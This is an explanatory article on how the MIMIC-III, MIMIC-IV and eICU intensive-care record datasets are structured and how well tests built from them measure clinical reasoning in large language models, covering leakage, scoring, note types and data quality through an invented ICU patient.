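# The MIMIC and eICU intensive-care datasets and how well they test clinical reasoning in AI

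## Hospital records as a test of clinical reasoning

MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU are three large collections of American hospital records, mostly from intensive care. (MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care.) Their makers have removed names and other identifying details so that outside researchers can study the records. Hospitals created the records to treat patients and bill for the treatment. Researchers now also use them to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers show a model part of a real patient's record, ask what is wrong with the patient or what should happen next, and compare the reply with an answer from the rest of the record or from a clinician.

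An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose heart, lungs, kidneys or other organs are failing or may soon fail. Monitors track heartbeat, blood pressure and oxygen around the clock, and staff may draw blood several times a day. A few days in an ICU therefore produce far more data than years of visits to a family doctor.

Those data go into the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's computer record of a patient's care. Part of it is structured data, meaning entries in table columns: laboratory values, drug doses, and the billing codes that a hospital assigns to diagnoses and procedures for payment, usually after the patient has left. The rest is mostly free text, such as nursing notes, radiology reports and the discharge summary that a doctor writes at the end. The difference matters for testing because a program can compare a laboratory value in one cell with yesterday's, but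 the doctor's reason for not worrying about that value, if the doctor wrote it down at all, is somewhere in the notes.

PhysioNet, an online archive of medical research data, opens the three collections to researchers who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI copied this arrangement for its own patient datasets, according to its *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025).

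### The parts of clinical reasoning

Medical educators have no agreed definition of clinical reasoning. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) take this as established in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their working definition is integrating and updating information across time and sources to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem, and to reach defensible decisions about tests and treatment. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop of abduction (proposing an explanation), deduction (working out what else should be true if the explanation holds) and induction (learning from what is found). For a test that uses hospital records, it is more practical to divide clinical reasoning into the clinician's tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, revising the judgement as evidence arrives, choosing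 treatment, and recognising when the record is not enough to reach a conclusion.

Most tests give the model a finished summary, so they don't measure how well it gathers information. A doctor at the bedside starts with little and has to decide what to ask and which test to order. Testing that skill requires an agent, a language model that retrieves records and runs tools over several steps before it answers. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, the Stanford physician Jonathan Chen says that chatbots "say things" while AI agents "can do things." A closed record set limits such testing, because if an agent asks for a scan that nobody ordered at the time, there is no result to give it.

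Diagnosis usually begins with a differential, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the findings. A test that scores only the final diagnosis doesn't measure how that list was formed. Jiang and colleagues review a study in which Rao and colleagues took 21 models through 29 standardised cases stage by stage. The models did best on the final diagnosis and on management, and worst on the early differential, where they tended to settle on one disease while several were still possible.

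Medical schools have long used the Script Concordance Test to assess how people revise a judgement. Each item gives a hypothesis and then a new finding, and the test-taker marks on a scale from −2 to +2 how far the finding should move the hypothesis. The score depends on agreement with a panel of experts. McCoy and colleagues, whose study is also covered in the review by Jiang and colleagues, gave 750 such items to ten models and found that the models chose +2 and −2 too often and the neutral mark too seldom. ER-Reason applies the same approach to real emergency department notes, with 787 items on 194 cases. ICU data look well suited to this kind of test because the evidence arrives hour by hour and is time-stamped.

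Treatment is harder to score, because two good doctors can choose different plans and both be right. A marking scheme that experts agree on in advance can help. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used one that 25 physicians had helped to develop for five written cases. OpenAI's o1-preview scored a median of 86% of the points, compared with 34% for physicians with ordinary reference tools. A hospital record has no such scheme and contains only the plan the doctors carried out.

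The fifth part is abstention, which means stating that the record is not enough to answer the question. A test can reward this only if "cannot tell" is the right answer to some of its items. A milder version tests whether a model preserves doubt already expressed in a document. Du and colleagues, whom Jiang and colleagues cite, annotated 1,200 clinical documents on a five-level scale of certainty and found that models kept the original level in under half of cases. The models presented some "possible" findings as definite and made some definite findings vague.

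All of these scores measure what a model writes. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) calls this "expressed clinical reasoning" and separates it from the model's internal process, general clinical competence and benefit to patients. Some evidence supports separating written reasoning from the internal process. In another study from the same review, Afolabi and colleagues deleted the steps of models' written reasoning one at a time and found that only about a tenth of the deletions changed the answer. That study was small, covering three models on multiple-choice questions, and deleting a step may leave the answer unchanged because another step repeats it.

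### Anatomy of a test item

Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) lists four things that turn a dataset into a test: the material the model must analyse, an instruction, a reference response and a scoring method. With hospital records there has to be a fifth, a cut-off time, because the record runs on past the moment of the decision. An invented patient shows how they fit together. A 68-year-old woman enters the ICU at 08:00 with a fever and low blood pressure, and the laboratory reports these values over the day:

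| Time | White cells (thousand per µL) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Creatinine (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 12:00 | 17.8 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 20:00 | 19.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

A high white cell count suggests infection, high lactate suggests that tissues are short of oxygen, and creatinine rises when the kidneys stop clearing it. Suppose the cut-off is 12:00. The model receives the patient's age, the reason for admission and the first two rows, and must predict whether her creatinine will reach twice its 08:00 level by midnight. The reference answer is "yes" because 2.3 is more than twice 1.1, so "yes" scores one point and "no" scores none.

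A reference answer, or label, is the answer researchers count as correct when they score the model. In this item, the label comes from arithmetic. If the question becomes "Why is her blood pressure low?", the label has to come from a person: the doctor who wrote "septic shock" (a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection) in the discharge summary, the coder who billed for it, or a clinician who read the case years later for the test. These people may disagree, and they all know how the case turned out, while the model has only the information available at 12:00.

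Scoring is also harder when the reply is free text. Counting shared words can give high marks to a summary that leaves out the word "fever". *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the later journal article on the Stanford test suite, instead uses three language models to grade each reply against a rubric. Their grades agreed with clinicians' ratings at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.43).

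Leakage means that the model is given information that was not available at the time of the decision, or that gives away the answer. The model can then score very well without any reasoning. If the invented patient's item includes the 20:00 row, the model can just read off the 2.3. A billing code for acute kidney failure or a sentence in the discharge summary would also give away the answer. Time stamps can also cause leakage. Suppose a nurse draws blood for a culture at 09:00 and bacteria grow two days later. If the database files the result under the time of the draw, a filter that keeps everything before 12:00 will include it.

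In many tests on ICU data, the model gives a risk instead of a yes or no, and researchers then usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, with ties counting half. Suppose the model gives the invented woman a 70% risk that her creatinine will double and gives a second patient 50%, and both patients' creatinine doubles. Three other patients, whose creatinine does not double, get 20%, 40% and 60%. There are six pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The woman ranks above all three patients without the outcome and the second patient ranks above two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

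The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. If the model halved all of them, the AUROC would still be 0.83, although a doctor might respond quite differently to a risk of 35% than to one of 70%. The AUROC also doesn't reflect how the model arrived at its ranking.

### From examination questions to records

For several years the standard test of medical language models was the licensing exam, usually in the form of MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American exam. Models now answer about 99% of MedQA correctly, according to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, so its scores no longer distinguish good models from one another. The format was also a problem from the start, because whoever writes an exam question has already picked out the relevant facts, left out the rest and put the right answer among the options.

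The source cited most often for how rarely researchers test language models on real patient data is *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a systematic review in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. Three reviewers sorted 519 studies by the data, tasks and measures they used. Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care, while 44.5% tested medical knowledge, such as with exam questions. Accuracy was the main measure in 95.4% of the studies, and 1.2% looked at calibration and uncertainty, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

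The 5% figure is out of date, though writers still quote it in the present tense. The review's search covered studies published between 1 January 2022 and 19 February 2024, so it closed less than fifteen months after the release of ChatGPT. The press release for the review, JAMA's *Testing and evaluation of health care applications of large language models* (2024), is from October of that year. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies up to September 2025, of which 1,048, or 23%, used real patient data. A language model helped sort the studies, so some of the rise from 5% may come from a different way of counting. Exam-style studies still outnumbered those with real data, at 1,704, and only 19 of the studies with patient data were prospective randomised trials.

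In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether good exam scores carry over to real patients. They matched each MedQA question to ten real progress notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the notes. It scored 29% on notes matched to questions it had answered correctly, so a correct exam answer barely predicted success on the matching notes. Llama 3 ranked sixth of seven models on the exam and first on the notes.

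Those numbers are rougher evidence than they appear. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and two cases that share a diagnosis may have little else in common. For some of the other models, scores on the matching notes were 12 to 14 points higher when the exam answer was correct, which is not negligible. All seven models are also old now.

Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) describes BRIDGE, a set of tasks on real clinical text from researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The best of 95 models scored as high as 92 on medical exams but 44.8% on BRIDGE. BRIDGE includes billing codes and information extraction, in nine languages, so a low total may reflect weak billing-code or language skills as much as weak reasoning.

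Models sometimes do well on real records. Brodeur and colleagues took 79 emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital that MIMIC's ICU data comes from. OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis using the records available at three points: triage, the first physician's evaluation, and admission. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. At triage, the model had the exact or a very close diagnosis in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. By admission the gap had narrowed, with the model at 79.7% and the physicians at 75.9% and 68.4%. According to the medical news service epocrates, the version *Science* published in April 2026 covered 76 cases and had similar results at triage, with 67.1% for the model and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

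In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, concluded broadly that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, without making real-time decisions or managing a patient. Of the five parts of clinical reasoning, the experiment tested diagnosis and, through its three cut-offs, revision to some extent. It supports a strong claim about those two parts, but it did not test treatment and so supports no claim about it.

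The same two questions apply to MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU: which of the five parts of clinical reasoning can a test on these datasets measure, and how much can we conclude from a good score? The datasets contain enormous numbers of real values and time stamps, but only for what somebody measured, ordered or wrote down. Stanford HAI considers MIMIC inadequate for testing the long-term care of chronic disease.

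## What MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV contain

Both MIMIC datasets come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) prepares them for release. MIMIC-III is older and smaller, but it includes notes that doctors and nurses wrote during the stay, which matter more than size for testing clinical reasoning. MIMIC-IV has about eight times as many patients and better records of treatment, but its only notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports.

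### MIMIC-III

MIMIC-III covers people who were in the hospital's ICUs between 2001 and 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 38,597 adults with 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 ICU stays. An ICU stay is one continuous period in an intensive care unit, so an admission can include several. The paper gives 53,423 as the number of admissions in one place, but its breakdown by unit shows that this is the number of ICU stays. The dataset also has 7,870 newborns. Studies that include them report larger totals, such as the 46,520 patients and 58,976 admissions in *Hospital Re-Admission Prediction Using Named Entity Recognition and Explainable Machine Learning*.

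Adults in MIMIC-III had a median age of 65.8 years, a median ICU stay of 2.1 days and a median hospital stay of 6.9 days. Patients died in 11.5% of adult admissions. Diseases of the heart and circulation were the main billing diagnosis in 36.6% of stays, so a random sample of cases will lean heavily towards cardiology.

The data are in 26 tables. Five record who the patients are and where they were in the hospital, five are dictionaries, and the other sixteen record the care the patients received. Each row in the main bedside table contains a code number, a value and a time, and a dictionary gives the meaning of the code, such as "heart rate". Nurses confirmed vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure about once an hour. On average, an admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results. Some patients also have waveforms, the continuous traces from the bedside monitors.

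The hospital switched its bedside record system from Philips's CareVue to iMDsoft's MetaVision in about 2008, partway through data collection. MIMIC-III combines most of the data from the two systems, but they stored fluids so differently that each has its own table for fluids given to patients. Records of bedside procedures with start and end times exist only for MetaVision patients. The two systems also use different code numbers for bedside items, and according to the MIMIC documentation, numbers below 220000 belong to CareVue. If a researcher looks up a vital sign only under its MetaVision number, the CareVue patients will appear never to have had it measured, and a language model tested on their records will lack measurements that the ICU team had.

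MIMIC-III has not changed since version 1.4 was published in September 2016 (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*). That version added a large amount of text that MetaVision users had selected from drop-down menus, so studies using earlier versions had less complete records for patients recorded in MetaVision.

### MIMIC-IV

The current version of MIMIC-IV is v3.1, from October 2024, which was still the latest in November 2026. It covers 364,627 adults, with 546,028 hospital admissions and 94,458 ICU stays from 2008 to 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024).

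Most of these people were never in intensive care. The emergency department saw 141,175 without admitting them. The other 223,452 had at least one hospital admission, but only 65,366, fewer than one in five of the total, had an ICU stay. ICU patients were much sicker than admitted patients overall. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an earlier version, v2.2, the average admission lasted 4.5 days and 2.1% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 11.0 days and 11.6% for ICU patients. A test of how well a model predicts death therefore differs considerably depending on whether its builders sampled from all admissions or only from those with an ICU stay.

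The contents of MIMIC-IV also vary by version. Version 2.0 (June 2022) dropped newborns, and v2.1 removed a group of patients whom the makers keep back for testing. Version 3.0 (July 2024) added data from 2020 to 2022, which raised the number of admissions from 431,231 to 546,028. It also accidentally changed the code numbers of some laboratory tests, which v3.1 corrected. A script written for v2.2 could have missed some laboratory results when run on v3.0, so a test on MIMIC-IV needs to name its exact version.

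MIMIC-IV groups its tables into two modules by source system. The hospital module (`hosp`) comes from the hospital-wide EHR, and the ICU module (`icu`) comes from MetaVision. Laboratory results are in `hosp` and cover the whole admission, while bedside charting is in `icu` and stops when the patient leaves the ICU.

Three further datasets link to MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-IV-Note contains the free text, made up of 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV-Note*, 2023). MIMIC-IV-ED contains observations from the emergency department, and MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports. The table below takes the sizes of these last two datasets from Brown BCBI's *MIMIC-IV*, a Brown University guide.

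| Dataset | Years | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV v3.1 | 2008–2022 | Structured data on 546,028 admissions and 94,458 ICU stays |
| MIMIC-IV-Note v2.2 | 2008–2019 | 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports |
| MIMIC-IV-ED v2.2 | 2011–2019 | 425,087 emergency visits, of which 203,016 led to admission |
| MIMIC-CXR | 2011–2016 | 377,110 images from 227,835 chest X-ray examinations |

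The notes almost certainly do not cover the admissions that v3.0 added, though the makers don't say so explicitly. They released version 2.2 of the notes in January 2023, a year and a half before v3.0, when the data in MIMIC-IV ended in 2019. In June 2026, the MIMIC documentation still listed v2.2 as the version of the notes. MIMIC-IV therefore has laboratory values, drug doses and billing codes for the first three years of the Covid-19 pandemic, but no discharge summaries. At most 61% of the admissions in v3.1 can have a discharge summary.

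Mixing versions can cause trouble in tests. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes its structured data from v3.1 and its notes and emergency data from v2.2. Models in that test can reply that the record lacks the data to settle a question. For a patient from 2021, that reply might be right only because nobody has released the notes, even though the hospital had them. Test builders can avoid this problem by leaving out the later admissions. *EHR-Complex* (2026) avoids it by using only the structured tables of v3.1.

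MIMIC-CXR covers only patients who came through the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. A test that needs X-rays, notes and emergency observations for the same patient is therefore limited to six years out of fifteen and excludes planned admissions.

### One patient in the tables

Suppose the invented woman from the previous section reached the emergency department in 2016 and entered the ICU three hours later.

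| Time | Event | Where the data go |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 05:00 | She arrives in the emergency department | `transfers` |
| 05:10 | A nurse takes her temperature and blood pressure | MIMIC-IV-ED |
| 05:30 | A doctor orders a chest X-ray | `poe` |
| 06:00 | Staff take the X-ray and a radiologist reports on it | MIMIC-CXR; `radiology` in MIMIC-IV-Note |
| 08:00 | She enters the ICU | `admissions`, `transfers`, `icustays` |
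| 08:00 onwards | Nurses chart her pulse, blood pressure and breathing | `chartevents` |
| 08:00, 12:00, 20:00 | The laboratory measures white cells, lactate and creatinine | `labevents` |
| 09:00 | A nurse draws blood for a culture | `microbiologyevents` |
| 09:15 | A doctor prescribes an antibiotic | `poe`, `prescriptions`, `pharmacy` |
| 09:40 | A nurse gives the antibiotic | `emar`, `emar_detail` |
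| 10:00 | A nurse starts fluids and a drug to raise her blood pressure | `inputevents`, `ingredientevents` |
| 11:00 | A nurse measures her urine | `outputevents` |
| 14:00 | Staff put her on a ventilator | `procedureevents` |
| Day 4 | She moves to an ordinary ward | `transfers` |
| Day 9 | She goes home and a doctor writes the summary | `admissions`; `discharge` in MIMIC-IV-Note |
| Later | Coders assign diagnoses and procedures for billing | `diagnoses_icd`, `procedures_icd`, `drgcodes` |

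`chartevents` is the largest of the ICU tables and holds nearly everything staff record at the bedside that has no table of its own. Each row gives the time the measurement applied and the time staff validated it. These times can differ, and a strict test would use the second, because nobody could have relied on the value in the system before then. When the woman moves to the ward on day 4, the frequent record of her vital signs ends, although ward staff were surely still taking her blood pressure. Her laboratory results continue until she leaves.

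`labevents` has a row for each laboratory measurement, along with its normal range. How often a test appears depends on how often a doctor ordered it. Results from the same tube of blood share a specimen number. Some rows come from outpatient clinics, as do some in `omr`, a small table of blood pressure, height, weight, body mass index and estimated kidney function. `omr` may be quite useful for this woman, because her creatinine of 1.1 at 08:00 means something different if her kidneys were already working poorly a year ago.

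`microbiologyevents` has only the final result of each culture, not the interim reports that a laboratory normally sends while the bacteria are still growing. Doctors may change the antibiotic because of those reports. A model choosing a treatment for the woman on day 2 can therefore have less information than her doctors had if the test's builders hide the culture result, or more if they show it.

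Of the four drug tables, `prescriptions` and `pharmacy` record what doctors ordered, while `emar` and `emar_detail` record what nurses gave. The times in `emar` are precise because nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug, but the hospital introduced the scanners gradually between 2014 and 2016. Earlier patients often have only a prescription, which doesn't prove that anyone gave the drug. ICU drips are better documented, and for the whole period. `inputevents` records the start, end, rate and amount of each drip, and `ingredientevents` breaks the fluid down into water, calories and so on.

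The remaining ICU tables are simpler. Each row of `outputevents` records one volume at one time, `procedureevents` records the start and end of treatments such as ventilation, and `datetimeevents` stores dates, such as that of the last dialysis. Among the hospital tables, `services` gives the specialty in charge of the patient and `hcpcsevents` lists charges for particular services. For the billing tables, professional coders read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnoses to each admission, in an order that only roughly follows importance.

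### What the doctors were thinking

MIMIC contains far more structured data than text. MIMIC-III averages 4,579 charted observations per admission, or about 228 million for its adults. MIMIC-IV has 1.8 times as many ICU stays, so if staff charted at a similar rate, its `chartevents` table alone has around 400 million rows. Its `emar` table had about 28 million rows in v2.2, based on the makers' remark that 713,117 rows were roughly 2.5% of it. By comparison, MIMIC-IV has 2.65 million notes, and seven out of eight are radiology reports.

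Counting rows somewhat exaggerates the difference between the amount of structured data and the amount of text, since a row holds a single value and a discharge summary can run to two thousand words. The kinds of note that are missing matter more than the number. MIMIC-IV has no admission notes, daily progress notes, nursing notes or written advice from specialists, where staff record their thinking before they know how the case will end.

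At 12:00, the invented woman's lactate has risen from 2.4 to 3.9. The doctor on duty may suspect pneumonia, think a urinary infection less likely, and order a scan to rule out a perforated bowel. MIMIC-IV will contain the order in `poe`, with its time and little else, and the radiologist's later report. The report's "indication" section normally gives the reason for the scan, perhaps in a few words about fever and abdominal pain. This may be the dataset's closest thing to a dated record of what the doctor was considering. The dataset doesn't include the doctor's ranking of the three diseases or reason for treating her before the scan came back.

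`chartevents` includes a problem list with just over 1,000 distinct problems, each with a time. Most of the entries are about the care plan rather than a running diagnosis, and staff made them when the nurses changed shift at 7am or 7pm.

The discharge summaries include findings from the physical examination, the patient's condition on leaving, the drugs to take at home and the interpretation of scans, none of which have a counterpart in MIMIC-IV's own tables. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) found this in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, when they used a language model to turn 300,720 of the summaries into structured tables. They also extracted ten times as many medical history entries as the billing codes provide. Three doctors compared samples of the extracted data with the original text and judged at least 92% of the items correct in every section they reviewed.

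The software that hides names in the summaries also replaced some harmless clinical words and parts of section headings with three underscores. The 2023 paper on MIMIC-IV describes the sections on social history and discharge instructions as deleted, but Schwethelm and colleagues found text under discharge instructions in 97% of the summaries. Researchers should therefore check the files before relying on that description.

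The "brief hospital course", which appears in 88.8% of the summaries, describes what happened and how the doctors responded. It is the section closest to a record of clinical reasoning, but it is written with hindsight. If the woman turned out to have pneumonia, the doctor writing the summary has little reason to mention that the bowel was also suspected, or that nobody was sure for six hours. The summary can be used to check a model's final diagnosis, but it is a poor guide to whether the model's list of possible diagnoses at 12:00 was sensible.

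### The notes in MIMIC-III

MIMIC-III has many of the documents that MIMIC-IV lacks. The MIMIC documentation gives 2,083,180 notes, in fifteen categories. Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes*, merged the two nursing categories, removed children and invalid entries, and counted what was left. These are the five most common types:

| Type of note | Number | Share of admissions with at least one | Average length (words) |
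|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 506,528 | 73.0% | 241 |
| Radiology | 338,834 | 83.3% | 449 |
| Electrocardiogram | 123,042 | 61.3% | 43 |
| Physician | 92,426 | 18.2% | 1,369 |
| Discharge summary | 47,572 | 96.7% | 2,195 |

The others are echocardiogram reports, notes on nutrition, pharmacy, breathing support, rehabilitation, social work and case management, specialist consultations, and a general category.

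Physician notes are the most valuable for testing reasoning, but fewer than one admission in five has any. (*FineEHR* (2023) reports a similar share, 19.16%.) Admissions that do have them have roughly ten each, enough to follow how a judgement changed from day to day. The best are progress notes, which doctors usually write every day in four parts: what the patient reports, what the examination and tests show, the doctor's assessment, and the plan. In the assessment, a doctor might write that a fast heartbeat is probably due to sepsis because the patient also has a fever and a high white cell count. That sentence links evidence to a conclusion and is timestamped, so a test-builder could hide it and ask a model to supply it.

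Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *DENSE*, found progress notes in only 8.56% of hospital visits. More visits have physician notes, because that category also includes procedure notes, records of sudden events and other documents. The category has more than 800 different descriptions, with spellings such as "Physican" and "Progres Note", so a search for the exact phrase "progress note" misses some progress notes. Specialists' consultation notes are also hard to find. Hsu and colleagues counted them in 0.1% of admissions, but Keerthana and Gupta found more filed under the general and physician categories. They found 56 patients with at least ten visits and progress notes throughout.

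Nursing notes are far more plentiful. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports that a group of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III had new nursing text at most of the points where doctors might have changed the treatment. A program that learned treatment choices from structured data alone had an estimated value of 0.574, and adding the nursing notes raised this to 0.624. Nurses are at the bedside and may write that a patient is confused or in pain hours before a laboratory value changes. But their notes mostly record observations and care, and don't often include the doctor's reasons for choosing one drug over another.

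Hsu and colleagues tested how much clinical notes help to predict two outcomes. For readmission within 30 days of discharge, predicted from the whole admission, the notes were more useful than the structured data on most measures. For death in the hospital, predicted from the first 24 hours, the notes added almost nothing to 767 kinds of structured entry. The models were simple by today's standards, and a modern language model might get more out of the text. Still, if a program can predict death about equally well without the notes, a good score on that task is weak evidence that a model follows a clinician's reasoning.

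Physician and nursing notes almost always have a time of day, so someone building a test can cut the record off at 12:00 and keep only what staff had written by then. Discharge summaries, electrocardiogram reports and echocardiogram reports in MIMIC-III have only a date. An echocardiogram from the day of the decision being tested may have been done before or after it, so the safe choice is to leave the report out.

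The latest notes are from 2012. Treatment has changed since then, so a model might lose points for recommending a better treatment than the doctors chose.

### Why the makers do not clean the data

The developers of both datasets reorganise the hospital's files, merge tables and remove identifying details, but they don't correct the clinical content. Johnson and colleagues warn users of MIMIC-IV to expect implausible values, because they deliberately left the data uncleaned so that it would resemble real hospital data. MIMIC-III's developers say they wanted to avoid building their own assumptions into the data. For example, a heart rate of 0 in `chartevents` may mean that a sensor fell off or that the patient's heart stopped. A researcher studying average heart rates would want to remove the zeros, but one studying cardiac arrest would need them and couldn't recover them if the developers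 had deleted them.

The MIMIC maintainers correct some mechanical faults. In MIMIC-III, they removed duplicate radiology reports, as well as observations dated more than a year from the admission, which came from typing errors in the date. MIMIC-IV also omits the old versions of entries that staff later rewrote, which MIMIC-III keeps and marks as errors. The maintainers do not correct contradictions in what staff wrote. For example, doctors write echocardiogram reports from a template, and according to the MIMIC documentation, a report may describe the same high pressure in the lung arteries as both mild and severe because someone forgot to delete one of the two phrases.

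Each research team therefore has to clean the data itself. The makers maintain a public repository of scripts, for example for finding periods of ventilation, but Schwethelm and colleagues complain that most teams still write their own and rarely publish them. Two tests that use the same task name may then include different patients and discard different values, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

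Uncleaned data can make a test more realistic, because doctors also have to spot values that can't be right. But errors in the data can also make the reference answer wrong. In the invented woman's test item, the right answer is "yes" because her creatinine more than doubles, from 1.1 to 2.3. If the first value had been entered as 11, the calculated reference answer would be "no". A careful model would conclude from the drop between 11 at 08:00 and 1.6 at 12:00 that the first value must be a mistake and answer "yes", but the test would mark that answer wrong.

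## What eICU contains

eICU covers 208 American hospitals, whereas both MIMIC datasets come from the computer systems of a single hospital. The eICU data come from a service run for these hospitals by the medical technology company Philips. Doctors and nurses at a remote centre watch the hospitals' ICU patients on screens, advise the bedside staff and alert them when a patient suddenly gets worse. Hospitals use such services to cover nights and to make up for a shortage of intensive-care specialists, particularly in rural areas.

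The remote staff work in a Philips program called eCareManager. eICU contains what people entered there, plus the data that each hospital's own systems sent to the program. If a hospital never connected its drug records to eCareManager, those records are not in eICU. *The Connected Intensive Care Unit Patient* (Essay, Shahin and colleagues, 2019) points out that it is also unclear which entries came from the bedside and which from the remote centre.

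### How the makers chose the patients

Philips keeps the data in a research archive that goes back to 2008, according to Philips' *eICU Research Institute*. The MIT laboratory that produces MIMIC worked with Philips to release a sample of it. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, give its size as 200,859 ICU stays by 139,367 patients, in 335 units at 208 hospitals, from 2014 and 2015. (A figure of 166,355 patients also appears in the literature. It is probably the number of hospital admissions.)

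To draw the sample, the makers found everyone discharged from the hospitals in 2014 or 2015 and picked one ICU stay for each person. They then sampled these stays at random within each hospital, keeping each hospital's share roughly the same as in the full archive. For each patient selected, they added all later stays, including those at other hospitals. Finally, they removed patients who had only been in step-down units, which care for people not ill enough for an ICU.

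Because the sample keeps each hospital's share of stays, large hospitals contribute far more than small ones. The 23 hospitals with at least 500 beds supply 37% of the stays, and the 46 with fewer than 100 beds supply 6%. The sample also represents Philips's customers rather than American ICUs in general. MIMIC's only hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, is not one of those customers, so the two datasets share no records, and researchers often use eICU to check models built on MIMIC.

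The eICU data are from 2014 and 2015, so they are now more than ten years old. Philips (2023) announced an updated version with 200,000 patients and data from 2020 and 2021, but in August 2026 PhysioNet's current version was still 2.0, which Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019) released as *eICU Collaborative Research Database*.

### The main tables

eICU has 31 tables. Nearly all of them identify the patient by the number of the ICU stay and give times in minutes from the start of that stay.

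Vital signs appear in two forms. `vitalPeriodic` comes straight from the bedside monitors, and nobody checked the values. The monitors supplied a reading every minute, and the archive keeps the median of each five minutes. This hides short events. If the five readings were 88, 90, 0, 0 and 91, the archive would keep only 88. The table has about 146 million heart rates, with at least one for 96% of stays. `nurseCharting` has the values from the nurses' charts, usually about one an hour.

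The nurses' values are more plausible than the monitors'. In *Errors in Vital Sign Recording Within a Publicly Accessible ICU Research Database*, O'Halloran, Veldhoen and Maslove judged 15.1% of monitor readings of central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart) to be probable errors, compared with 4.3% of nurse-verified readings. Many of the bad readings were around 270, possibly because staff were running an infusion through the line. For temperature, the figures were 3.1% and 0.4%, and the usual cause seemed to be a value entered in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

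The `lab` table covers 158 kinds of laboratory test. Each hospital had to match its test names to a standard list when it joined the service, so researchers can look up creatinine under one name across all hospitals. According to the official documentation, the Lab for Computational Physiology's *eICU Collaborative Research Database*, standard results can still end up in a separate table, `customLab`, while a connection is down, and nobody has measured how often this happens. Each row in `lab` gives the time staff took the sample and the time the laboratory last revised the result. As with charted values in MIMIC-IV, an AI test with a strict time cut-off should use the later time.

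The `diagnosis` table lists active problems, which staff selected from menus during the stay. It contains 3,933 different problems, and 86% of patients have at least one in their first 24 hours. Each entry runs from general to specific, as in "endocrine, glucose metabolism, diabetes mellitus, type II, controlled". Unlike the billing codes in MIMIC, each entry has a time, so a researcher can see, for example, that staff added sepsis four hours after the patient arrived. This is at least a rough trace of a judgement changing, though the list doesn't include the finding that changed it.

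`treatment` works the same way, with 2,711 different entries. One patient in PhysioNet's *eICU Collaborative Research Database Demo 2.0*, a small public extract, has a cardiology consultation and a blood thinner at 70 minutes, a second consultation at 512 minutes and an external pacemaker at 838 minutes. The pacemaker suggests the heart was beating too slowly, but the table has no column for the reason.

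In the care plan tables, staff used multiple-choice lists to record who was looking after the patient, the goals of care, the prognosis and whether to attempt resuscitation. A test of how well a model predicts death should probably leave these tables out, since they can contain the staff's own prognosis.

### The APACHE score

eICU also comes with a ready-made estimate of many patients' risk of death. APACHE IV (Acute Physiology, Age, and Chronic Health Evaluation) bases this estimate on the patient's first 24 hours in the ICU. The inputs are measurements such as blood pressure and creatinine, the patient's age and long-term illnesses, some of the treatments, and the reason for admission. The formula is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability:

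*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

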